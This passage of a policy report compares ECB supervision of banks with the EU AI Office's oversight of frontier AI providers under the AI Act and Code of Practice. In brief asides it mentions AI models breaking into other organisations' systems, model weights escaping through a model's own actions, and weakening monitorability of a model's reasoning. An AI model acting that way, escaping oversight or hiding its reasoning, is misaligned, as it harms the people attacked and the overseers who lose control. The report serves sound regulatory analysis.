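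- **Restricted release.** It can give access only to vetted security companies that use the model to find flaws and repair them.
- **No release.** It can keep the model off the market until one of the other options works.

Whichever option the provider chooses, the Code requires it to assess the risk again before proceeding. If the model were already on the market, the provider might have to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The rule also covers development and the company's own use, so holding back the release may not be enough. Someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could cause damage on the company's own network. If that risk is unacceptable, the provider may have to stop training or using the model.

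Restricted release comes closest to the fine adjustment that capital allows. The provider can start with 20 customers and admit more as it gains experience. But it does not know how much risk each additional customer adds, since this depends on who the customer is and how well it protects its access. Even excellent safeguards against one risk, such as biological misuse, also do nothing to prevent another, such as voter manipulation, whereas spare capital can absorb losses from any source.

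For the same reason, a disagreement with the supervisor is harder to settle. If the AI Office thought the provider should have drawn the line at 30 tasks, it would have to argue about this particular test and these safeguards. It has no general-purpose reserve to increase while the argument continues.

The Code allows one kind of comparison between models, in which a provider argues that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This relieves the provider of some duties, such as publishing a summary of the Model Report. The provider must justify the comparison to the AI Office. Among other conditions, the reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A provider may therefore compare a new model with an older one that never went through the Code's procedure.

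### Whose loss counts

According to the ECB's guide, the ICAAP is meant to contribute to the bank's own continuity, so the losses that count are the bank's. If a bank sells unsuitable investments to pensioners, the harm to them enters its ICAAP only to the extent that it leads to compensation, fines or lost business. The public benefits indirectly, because a bank that survives can repay its depositors and does not destabilise other banks.

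This protection lasts only until the capital runs out. If a bank with €10 billion of capital loses €15 billion, its creditors, a deposit guarantee scheme or taxpayers may have to bear the other €5 billion, and further damage may spread through the financial system. The bank has little reason of its own to consider this harm to others. Regulators partly compensate by requiring systemically important banks to hold larger buffers.

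Most of the harm from AI falls on outsiders from the start. Suppose criminals use a model to attack hospitals and cause €5 billion of damage. To get compensation from the provider, victims would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the provider is legally responsible. If they recovered €100 million, the provider would bear 2% of the damage. A bank that loses €5 billion on its loans has to record the whole loss. An AI provider does suffer directly if someone steals its model or the model damages its systems, and a well-publicised disaster could drive away customers. But its profits and solvency don't measure the harm the Code is meant to prevent.

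AI providers and banks both have a motive to understate their risks. Shareholders often prefer higher dividends to more capital, and a bank that admits a weakness may face a higher capital requirement. But a bank also needs a realistic estimate of its losses, because it will lend too cheaply if the estimate is too low. Investors demand a higher return if they consider its capital too thin, as the ECB points out in its guide, and this reduces the bank's profits.

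An AI provider bears the whole burden of an unfavourable finding, such as a delayed launch or safeguards that annoy customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know that an attack was prevented. Competition makes delay more expensive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, so a month's delay would take up more than a quarter of the time between releases.

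A provider can get a better result without lying, by stopping tests a little early, spending less effort on prompts, or setting a tier just above the score it expects. The Code has rules against this, including a requirement to draw out the model's full abilities. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include enough independence for the staff who assess risks, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These measures work only if staff or the AI Office notice a problem, whereas if a bank's forecast of ordinary loan losses is too optimistic, the losses will eventually show up in its own accounts.

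### Who writes the criteria

Providers also write the criteria, which matters if they have an incentive to be lenient. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces the Act against definitions it has little power over. In Lena's view, assessing safety requires both technical findings and decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Providers make these decisions, and no rule obliges them to present them as decisions.

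Two of her examples come from the system card (a public report on tests and risks) for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, the refusal did not show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. The company also reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released Astra anyway, relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of its ability to monitor that reasoning.

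Counting refusals as successes was a cautious choice. The monitoring decision is more troubling, because OpenAI set the limit at the level the model had already reached. Martino Lena considers both choices defensible but objects that outsiders cannot easily recognise them as choices or compare them with other companies' choices. The Code requires providers to justify their risk tiers but lets them decide how much justification is enough.

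Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which a provider has to make value judgements about acceptable risk. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, so the AI Office could see which of them take similar positions and which are consistent outliers. She does not want the AI Office to set fixed safety standards, which she thinks would be too optimistic given the speed of the technology. She also writes that signing the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but the amended Act rules this out. The AI Office is therefore in a slightly stronger position than she describes, because it remains free to reject a signatory's criteria.

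Carey criticises the law itself for leaving providers to define systemic risk. Such delegation is common in risk regulation, but he finds it unusual for harms so severe and wide-ranging. He expects developers to concentrate on risks they can measure and model technically. As evidence, he cites a draft of the Code that moved fundamental rights from the risks every provider had to assess to a list of others to consider. The final Code also leaves fundamental rights out of its four compulsory risks, although one of the four, harmful manipulation, overlaps with those rights. Carey also objects that model providers took part in drafting the Code, and so helped to define their own obligations.

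There is a good case for letting companies set the tiers while the science is young. The Code describes the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a threshold that looks sensible today could be useless once a new training technique arrives. One of Carey's own examples, EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, supports this. The rules rested on the belief that sparing small fish would prevent overfishing, but experts later questioned the practice because removing the large fish had weakened the genetic stock. Legislators who wrote today's cyber tests into law could make a similar mistake, and would need longer than a company to correct it. If several providers try different tiers, the AI Office can also learn from the differences, if it can see them.

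Banks also choose much of the method they use to assess themselves, including how they define internal capital. The ECB's guide discourages them from using methods they do not fully understand, such as purchased models not adapted to the bank.

The bank's freedom has firmer limits, however. The legal minimum applies whatever its ICAAP shows, and the supervisor can compare the bank's figure with its own estimate. Regulators have also narrowed that freedom. The Basel framework of 2004 allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate even the legal minimum, but the Basel Committee later found that these models gave widely differing results for similar assets. Since 2025, EU law has been phasing in a floor that will generally stop a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the result under the standard method.

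A similar floor for AI would need a standard method for measuring risks such as a model's contribution to cyberattacks, and no such method exists. The Code does set a minimum for security, where it could draw on an older discipline. Every provider's Security Goal must cover a group of attackers with a stated size, budget and amount of time. The same approach could extend to risk tiers as tests mature. For now, a provider can produce a Framework with all the right headings without showing that its tiers make the risk acceptable. METR published a sample Framework for an imaginary developer, including a section on risk tiers, and stated that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

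### Who answers for the decision

The management body of a bank approves the main parts of the bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), including the list of material risks, the methods, and important assumptions such as the confidence level. It then signs the capital adequacy statement. In the ECB's view, a sound statement shows that the management body understands what drives the bank's capital needs and where the bank is vulnerable. The bank decides, within national rules, who may sign on the body's behalf. Signing makes it harder for directors to claim later that they knew nothing about the estimate, though it does not make the estimate more accurate.

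The supervisor also examines the members of a bank's management body. Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires them to have a good reputation, enough knowledge, skills and experience, and enough time for the job. The ECB checks this at each bank it supervises directly, before or after their appointment depending on national law. It can refuse someone who does not understand the bank's risks.

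The AI Act gives the AI Office no say in who sits on a provider's board, and the Code relies instead on how it divides responsibility for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing companies' risk governance, listed these responsibilities and the Code's rule on go/no-go decisions together under decision-making. The connection matters because a limit of 40 tasks is of little use if the head of product can waive it just before a launch.

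A smaller company may assign oversight to a single board member instead of a committee. In a company of any size, the management body must make sure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power has no obvious counterpart in the ICAAP guide, but a safety team needs it to test a model properly. In the Model Report, the provider must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office can therefore reconstruct the procedure, but the Code does not require any named person to vouch for the result.

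Internal auditors are meant to tell the board whether the procedure works. Article 73 requires banks to review their ICAAP internally on a regular basis, and the ECB expects all three lines of defence to take part. The Code requires providers to assign someone to give evidence-based assurance that their risk management is adequate. The arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient includes an internal audit function or an equivalent, but a provider that chooses another arrangement has to involve internal auditors only "if available".

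Gomez and colleagues, who wrote their paper to help with this part of the Code, distinguish three things an AI company's auditors could examine:

- **The model.** Auditors can check whether tests reflect what the model can really do and whether its filters hold. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly.
- **The systems around the model.** These include access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents. They change more slowly, and auditors can apply ordinary IT and security skills.
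- **Governance.** Auditors can check who may approve a release, who can override a safeguard and how warnings reach the board. Such audits cost the least and stay valid the longest.

A December 2025 paper found that outside checks at AI companies concentrated on particular model abilities and on security certifications. It found little evidence that these checks covered company-wide governance or a company's compliance with its own safety framework. An auditor with no expertise in cyberattacks could check the hypothetical provider's compliance by establishing whether it treated a score of 44 as having reached the tier and followed its rules for that tier.

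It is much harder to judge whether 40 was the right threshold. The Code calls for assurance that the processes are adequate, so checking that staff followed them is not enough. It does not require separate validators like those in a bank, so the judgement may fall to auditors or outside specialists who understand both the technology and the threat.

Such people are scarce, and they need access to some of the company's most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. This helps protect secrets, but it lets a company employee decide how much the specialists see. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who doubt that auditors can remain independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

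## How the supervisor checks the firm's assessment

Banks and AI providers assess their own risks and send the documents to their supervisors. The ECB must review every large bank and tell it the outcome, normally in a decision that sets its capital requirement for the following year. The AI Office may question a provider and test its model, but the AI Act does not require the Office to reach a conclusion about any Framework or Model Report.

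### How the ECB reaches a decision

The ICAAP is only one of the things the ECB looks at in the SREP. Under the EBA's guidelines, supervisors assess four elements:

- the business model, where they ask whether the bank can earn enough over the next 12 months and whether its strategy will keep it profitable for at least three years;
- governance and risk management, including whether the management body controls the business and whether the bank can produce reliable figures about its own risks;
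- risks to capital, meaning possible losses from loans, market prices, interest rates and operational failures, and whether the ICAAP covers them convincingly;
- risks to liquidity and funding, meaning whether the bank could still make its payments if depositors withdrew their money or investors stopped lending to it.

For the last element, banks prepare a second self-assessment that deals with cash instead of capital.

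Supervisors score each element and then give the bank an overall score from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), with a plus or minus to refine a 2 or a 3. For the main financial risks, they start from a score that software calculates from the bank's regular reports. The Joint Supervisory Team can then change this score within set limits, based on what it knows about the bank. Without such limits, strict and lenient teams could score similar banks very differently.

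Comparing banks also helps reveal weak assumptions. The hypothetical bank that lends heavily to property developers in one region may have assumed that property prices would fall by 10% in a recession. If similar banks assumed 25%, the team can ask why this bank was more optimistic, even if the team has no forecast of its own.

Sometimes the ECB sets all banks the same exercise. In 2026 it asked each bank to work out which geopolitical events could reduce its ratio of highest-quality capital by at least three percentage points. Some banks appeared overly optimistic about how their balance sheets would grow in such conditions, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*. The ECB will use the results in its talks with banks and in the SREP.

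These talks go on throughout the year, so a bank usually knows its supervisors' main concerns before the ECB sends a draft decision. The hypothetical bank's draft would set out its Pillar 2 requirement of 2.1% and the reasons for it. The bank normally has two weeks to comment in writing. It might argue that the supervisors misread its loan contracts, or that it has sold part of the portfolio since their review. The ECB can keep its figure, but it must base its decision only on objections that the bank has had a chance to comment on.

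The ECB's Supervisory Board then completes the decision, and the ECB adopts it unless its highest body, the Governing Council, objects within at most ten working days. In 2025 the ECB sent its drafts by the end of July and the final decisions by the end of October, and the new requirements applied from January 2026. Banks with a stable risk profile and no new requirements received a shorter "operational letter" with the outcome of their review.

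### What the latest reviews found

The ECB assessed 105 banks in 2025 and gave them an average score of 2.5, slightly better than 2.6 the year before. No bank received a 1, and about a quarter scored in the weakest range, 3 to 4. Asset managers and custodians, which look after securities for clients, did best. Retail and consumer lenders and small local lenders were weaker, and a significant share of them scored 3 or worse.

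The ECB (2026) published its next results on 19 November 2026 and announced that it would keep capital requirements broadly stable for 2027. Bentzien (2026) writes in *EZB*, a Dow Jones report, that the results cover 108 banks and that the average score stayed at 2.5. The share of banks that kept their previous score rose to 86%, from 75% in 2025. This could mean that the banks have changed little or that supervisors are slow to revise their opinions, but the aggregate figures do not show which.

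In 2025, supervisors' scores for interest rate risk changed more often than any others. The ECB attributes this partly to a multi-year campaign of on-site inspections, and partly to changing interest rates and a revision of its own method.

Many of the weaknesses supervisors find have little to do with how much capital a bank holds. Bentzien reports that in 2026, 92% of the banks had shortcomings in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers or the control of IT risks. The ECB imposed new qualitative measures, which require a bank to fix a problem, on 78 banks. A third of the measures concerned credit risk, 24% internal governance and 12% operational risk, according to trend's *EZB*. The ECB has deliberately concentrated such measures on the most serious problems, so the fall of about half in their number in a year does not mean that the banks had half as many problems.

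The ECB also used, for the first time, a revised method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement. According to Libnanews' *Banks* (2026), the new method should reflect each bank's own risks more accurately and avoid counting risks that the general minimum already covers. The part of the requirement that banks must meet with the highest-quality capital rose on average from 1.1% to 1.2% of risk-weighted assets.

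### How the ECB checks what banks tell it

Banks regularly send the ECB standardised data on their loans, capital and liquidity, so supervisors can compare the ICAAP with figures they already have. If these are not enough, the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation lets the ECB demand any information it needs for its work from the bank, its staff and the companies to which it has outsourced tasks. They cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. The ECB can also open an investigation, in which it examines books and records and asks for written or oral explanations, and it can inspect the bank's premises, without warning if necessary.

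Some countries require a court's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that any use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

An inspection can show whether a bank does what its documents describe. For example, a bank's internal capital assessment (ICAAP) may rely on yearly checks of all large loans to property developers. Inspectors can pull 200 loan files and find that in 60 of them, staff skipped the check or copied the previous year's valuation. The bank's calculation could be free of errors and still rest on property values that nobody had verified. Someone from outside the Joint Supervisory Team leads the inspection, to keep some distance from the bank's daily supervision.

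The AI Office's powers to inspect premises and interview people cover only AI systems, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. To check a model, the Office depends on documents, answers to its questions and its own tests.

This matters most for the Code's rules on governance. A provider can describe a safety team that can stop a release, but the AI Office will struggle to find out from written answers whether anyone in the company listens to that team. A whistleblower might tell it. Without a tip, an inspector who interviewed several employees separately would have a better chance of noticing that the team was being ignored.

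### A Framework and a Model Report at the AI Office

Frameworks and Model Reports come from the Code, and the AI Act does not mention them. Signatories have promised to send them to the AI Office without being asked. A provider that has not signed the Code must draw up technical documentation about its model and give it to the Office on request, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act.

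Under the Code, a provider should send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the provider acts in good faith and sends an interim version, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore may not have time to study the report before customers start using the model.

After that, the law leaves nearly everything to the AI Office's discretion. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to the Office, so the Office cannot abandon the task. But the next four articles describe what it may do, and none sets a minimum amount of checking for each provider.

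| Article | What the AI Office or the Commission may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor whether providers comply with the Act and keep to the Code | None; companies that build on a model may submit complaints with reasons |
| 90 | Use its powers to look into a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel | It must first inform the board of Member State representatives |
| 91 | Request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
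| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | It must first consult the same board; the provider's information must be insufficient, or the evaluation must serve to investigate systemic risks |

The duties in the last column govern how the Office proceeds after it has decided to act. Reading a Model Report falls under the general monitoring in Article 89, which sets no deadline or method for it.

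Two outside groups, the Scientific Panel and companies that build products on a model, can prompt the Office to look more closely. The panel, which has 60 members, can send a qualified alert about a concrete risk at EU level or about a model that the Commission has yet to classify. It can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its own work. The companies have a legal right to complain. For example, a software firm that adapts a model for hospitals might do so if it noticed that the provider had concealed a serious limitation.

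The Office does not have to open a case in response to an alert or a complaint. An alert from the panel would be awkward to ignore, because the Office must inform the Member States' board before it uses its powers in response, and the panel's members would know they had sent it. A complaint from a single software firm carries less weight, although Mondaq notes that a well-supported one can provide the facts for an inquiry.

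In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider's model solved 44 of 100 cyberattack tasks. An official who reads the Model Report might wonder whether the testers gave the model enough attempts. The AI Office can discuss this informally with the provider, which the Commission prefers. It can also send a request under Article 91 for information such as the complete test records and the instructions the testers used. If the answers are insufficient, it can rerun the tests itself.

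### Testing the model

The AI Office's power to evaluate a model has no exact equivalent in banking. Bank supervisors can recalculate a bank's figures and examine its loan files, but they cannot rerun last year's lending under different conditions. The AI Office can repeat a provider's tests on the same model with better prompts and more computing time. If the model then solves more tasks than the provider reported, the provider has underestimated what it can do, and the Office can show this without relying on the provider's account.

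A test like this requires access to more than the safeguarded version of the model that the public uses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted two weeks before its enforcement powers began, sets out what it may demand. The list includes:

- access through a programming interface, the usual route for business customers;
- internal access, up to and beyond the level that the provider's own employees have;
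- the source code and the model's parameters;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model.

The Commission must specify the means, conditions and time limit for access to the model in a formal decision, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond. Without such requirements, a provider could technically comply while making the connection so slow that a large test would take months.

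The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the provider from learning the test questions, which it could otherwise use to train the model or to block those requests. It also protects any sensitive attack methods the evaluators use.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which gives the Commission more people to choose from, because those who know how to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that make them. A provider may object to an expert by sending the Commission its reasons.

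Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance only after it has asked for information and found it insufficient. It can skip that step only to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. An ECB team can inspect a bank without first exhausting its requests for documents. The AI Office's procedure is more protective of business secrets, but it could take too long for a model that the provider will replace within months.

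### No approval, no score

Under the Act, a provider that submits its Framework and Model Report receives no approval, score or certificate. The AI Office may tell the provider informally that it has no further questions, but that would not bind the Commission as a formal decision does.

If the Office does not respond to a provider's report, the provider may keep its model on the market. The lack of a response does not establish that the model is safe or that the provider has complied with the Act. Officials may have found the report convincing, may be preparing questions, or may not have read it yet. The Office can return to the matter later, although time limits apply to fines.

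If the Commission opens formal proceedings that could end in a fine and finds no grounds for one, it must close the proceedings by a decision. Such a decision is the closest thing to a clearance, and a provider that never came under suspicion does not get one. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the provider's information turns out to have been wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

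The right to be heard also arises at a different point. A bank can comment on a draft decision during an ordinary review, without having been accused of breaking a rule. An AI provider has a similar right when the Commission is considering a fine and sends it preliminary findings. The Commission must then give the provider at least 21 days to answer in writing and access to its file, with protections for business secrets. The provider has more time than the bank, but by then the Commission has provisionally concluded that the provider broke the law.

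The AI Office has good reasons not to give every Model Report a verdict. An approval would make the Office partly responsible for the provider's judgement, and the provider could cite the approval in its defence after an accident. Approval might also become a formality. Because the Office doesn't have to produce a result for each provider, it can spend its time on the reports that worry it most. The ECB has moved a little in this direction by sending short letters to stable banks and concentrating its measures on severe problems.

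But the provider then has no reliable way to learn that its assessment is weak. The supervisor tells the hypothetical bank every year that its view of property prices is too mild, or at least that its capital level is acceptable. An AI provider that set a risk tier too high might hear nothing and use the same tier for its next model. Without common scores to record, officials would also find it harder to compare providers consistently over time.

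### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used Article 91 to request information in August 2026, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, and some news reports appeared only after the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

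The date of 24 August fits the other evidence best. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirming that the Commission had used the new powers for the first time that week. The 29th cannot be right, because the press had already reported the requests by then. It was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the mistake.

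Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. It asked how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

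Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission's public figure was also "more than 30" companies, in the US, Europe and Asia. This may be the total for both sets. The sets may also overlap, since Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how many companies were in each set.

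The second set of requests shows that companies that avoid informal talks with the AI Office can face formal demands. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative before August, and he reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready. Companies that had spent the previous year in talks with the Office were in a better position than those that first heard from it through a formal demand.

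The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds weaker than the actual obligation. In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. The amended AI Act makes a similar distinction for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but Article 91, which covers models, does not. A model provider must supply the requested information and can be fined for ignoring the request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

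The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one does not mean that a company has broken the law. The requests followed a summer in which AI models from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the Commission later asked about such incidents specifically. As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

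If the AI Office asked several leading developers the same questions, it now has information it could use to compare them, much as the ECB compares banks. It could see, for instance, that four companies let outside testers work with a version of a model without its safeguards, while a fifth gave them only the public version. Model Reports are harder to compare because each provider chooses its own risk tiers and tests.

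The Office has opened other sources of information. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These channels could partly make up for the Office's lack of power to inspect a model provider's premises, since employees can report what a provider leaves out of its written answers. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

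### What the public learns

Banks must disclose their Pillar 2 requirement, and the ECB publishes a list of the requirements it has set. ING (2025) announced that its requirement would rise from 1.65% to 1.70% of risk-weighted assets on 1 January 2026. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that increase would require another €50 million of capital. In 2026 Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank announced lower requirements for the following year before the ECB released its overall results, according to cash.ch's *EZB sieht Banken robust trotz Krisen und spricht Warnung aus*.

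These figures show investors how much additional capital the supervisor thinks a bank needs and whether that view has changed. The ICAAP, the bank's score and most of the detailed findings remain confidential, so investors can't tell whether a higher requirement reflects risky property loans, poor governance or both. This information is kept secret because news that a bank had received a 4 could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor was trying to prevent.

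For AI providers, the situation is almost the reverse. The public may see at most a summary of the Framework or the Model Report, and the provider may leave out commercial secrets and details that would help attackers. Readers can learn which dangers the provider tested for and roughly what it found, but the provider writes the summary, and it does not show whether the AI Office agrees.

Publishing the Office's doubts about a model's safeguards would help businesses that want to build on the model, but it might also point criminals to a model with weak defences. The Commission could reduce this risk by waiting until the provider has fixed the fault, or by publishing only the general subject of its questions, such as external testing. In August it disclosed the subjects of its requests but not the providers' names.

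Each year the ECB reports how many banks scored badly, which types of bank were weakest and what kinds of faults supervisors found, without exposing individual banks. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish a similar overview of providers' assessments. The Office could do so voluntarily, but with perhaps 5 to 15 providers, it would be harder to keep each firm's results confidential. Even with 105 banks, the ECB combined two types of lender in one chart of its 2025 scores to protect individual results.

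## How often assessments are made, updated and reviewed

The ECB reviews all its banks on the same calendar, so it can compare them every year. The timing of an AI provider's assessments depends mostly on when it releases or changes a model, and the AI Office has no fixed schedule for reviewing what the provider sends.

### The bank's calendar

Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive sets no fixed frequency for the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP). Banks carry it out and submit it every year because the ECB expects them to.

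Article 97 requires the supervisor to update its review at least once a year for every bank in its examination programme, which sets out inspections and other checks for the coming 12 months. The ECB draws up such a programme for each bank it supervises directly, so it must update its review of all of them at least once a year. For banks outside a programme, supervisors set the frequency according to each bank's size, importance and complexity.

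Supervisors no longer examine each bank in full every year. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) describes a multi-year approach, in place since 2023, in which supervisors carry out a core assessment of each bank every year and add "modules", detailed reviews of particular risks, over several years. For the hypothetical bank that lends heavily to developers, they might review its property loans in detail every year and its trading business only every third year.

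The ECB has also moved most of the dates forward:

- The bank receives its examination programme before the year starts. Before 2025 it arrived during the first quarter.
- The Joint Supervisory Team discusses the draft results with the bank's management body between mid-June and mid-July.
- The bank now has four weeks instead of two to comment on the draft decision, which arrives by the end of July.
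- The final decision, due by the end of October, comes six weeks earlier than in previous cycles.

A bank whose requirement rises in January therefore has two months to adjust its dividend or retain more profit, up from a few weeks under the old timetable.

When the ECB announced the reform, Koranyi, a Reuters reporter, wrote that it might update a bank's SREP decision only every two years if the bank's risks had not materially changed. Until then, only a few banks had that option. The ECB still reviews each bank every year, but in years without a new decision, the previous one stays in force.

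The ECB is trying to react to serious problems faster than once a year. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, said the SREP would "move closer to real-time supervision". Supervisors now order a bank to fix a weakness as soon as they find it, instead of waiting for the autumn decision. This is one reason the number of new qualitative measures in SREP decisions fell from about 700 in 2021 to fewer than 400 in 2025. Since July 2025, banks have self-certified that they have dealt with minor findings. They keep the evidence for five years, and supervisors check samples.

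Banks also have to report some events promptly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must normally send an initial notice of a major IT incident within 24 hours of noticing it.

### The provider's calendar

A provider that signs the Code must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The provider must give the AI Office the text within five business days of confirming it.

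The provider then has to assess the Framework at least every 12 months, counted from the model's release. It checks whether its rules suit the models it has and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also lists every time it broke its own rules, explains why, and plans remedies if this could happen again. A supervisor could learn a great deal from the yearly assessment, but the Code requires the provider to send only the Framework and its updates. If the provider concludes that nothing needs to change, the AI Office receives nothing unless it asks.

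The Model Report is due by the day of release. If the provider uses the extra 15 business days the Code allows, its interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The detailed test results can follow.

After release, the provider has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

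- a material change in the model's abilities;
- a material change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better test methods, or evidence that the original tests were misleading.

A provider that deliberately changes its model must complete the new assessment and updated report before marketing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete them. It sends each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, though this deadline may be extended by 15 business days.

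The provider must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if a more capable model will appear within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines. These run from when the provider first learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, so a provider that first suspects in August that attackers used its model in May is not yet late.

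| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or their escape through the model's own actions | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

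Providers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread to other victims while the authorities wait. The initial report covers the known facts, including the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of its resolution.

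These dates come from the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act does not set a number of days for reporting incidents or a schedule for assessing systemic risks, so a provider that has not signed the Code has more room to argue about timing.

### One year for a bank and a provider

Suppose we compare a bank and a new AI provider over 2027. The provider signs the Code and releases three models, all above the compute threshold. Model A comes out in March, the cheaper and less capable Model B in June, and Model C, the most capable, in November. On 8 July the provider learns that criminals got past Model A's safeguards and used it in a serious cyberattack, which is resolved on 20 August.

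| 2027 | Bank and ECB | Provider and AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| January | The requirement from the 2026 decision takes effect | 25 January: notice that Model A has crossed the threshold |
| March | The bank submits its ICAAP documents | 1 March: Framework; 15 March: Model A and its Model Report |
| April | | 26 April: notice for Model B |
| June | Talks on the draft results begin | 14 June: Model B and its Model Report |
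| July | Talks end; the ECB sends its draft decision | 13 July: initial incident report |
| August | The bank comments on the draft | 10 August: second incident report |
| September | | 3 September: updated report on Model A; 13 September: notice for Model C |
| October | The ECB sends its final decision | 19 October: final incident report |
| November | | 8 November: Model C with an interim report; 29 November: full report |
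| December | The ECB sends the examination programme for 2028 | |

The provider makes 12 filings, and no rule sets a deadline for the AI Office to answer any of them. The bank makes one large submission, then receives a draft decision, a hearing and a final decision. The provider files more often than the bank only if the bank's routine quarterly data is excluded.

The September update also replaces the six-month update for Model A, which would have been due on 15 September. The provider's first yearly Framework assessment is due in March 2028, or earlier if the attack has given the provider reason to doubt the Framework.

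Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the main deadline for the Commission is that it must impose any fine within five years of the end of an infringement. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a general maximum of ten years. Providers must keep their risk management records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could therefore still investigate Model A's release in 2031, though a finding then would do little for the people who used the model in 2027.

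### Seven months is a long time in AI

The bank waits about seven months for a decision on its ICAAP. The documents it sends in March mostly describe its position at the end of the previous year, and the resulting requirement applies a year after that date. This delay is acceptable for most risks, because a portfolio of 20-year mortgages does not change much between March and October.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 17 changes of leader on its index of model capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about four times while the bank waited. The index compares models from all companies, so any one provider's range of models changes more slowly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of 110 days between major releases, which is about three a year, as in the example.

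If the AI Office took as long as the ECB, it would deliver its assessment of Model A in mid-October, three weeks before Model C's release. The assessment could still be useful, because customers would go on using Model A and the provider would probably reuse its test methods. But any doubts about those methods would come too late to influence Model B, and almost too late for Model C.

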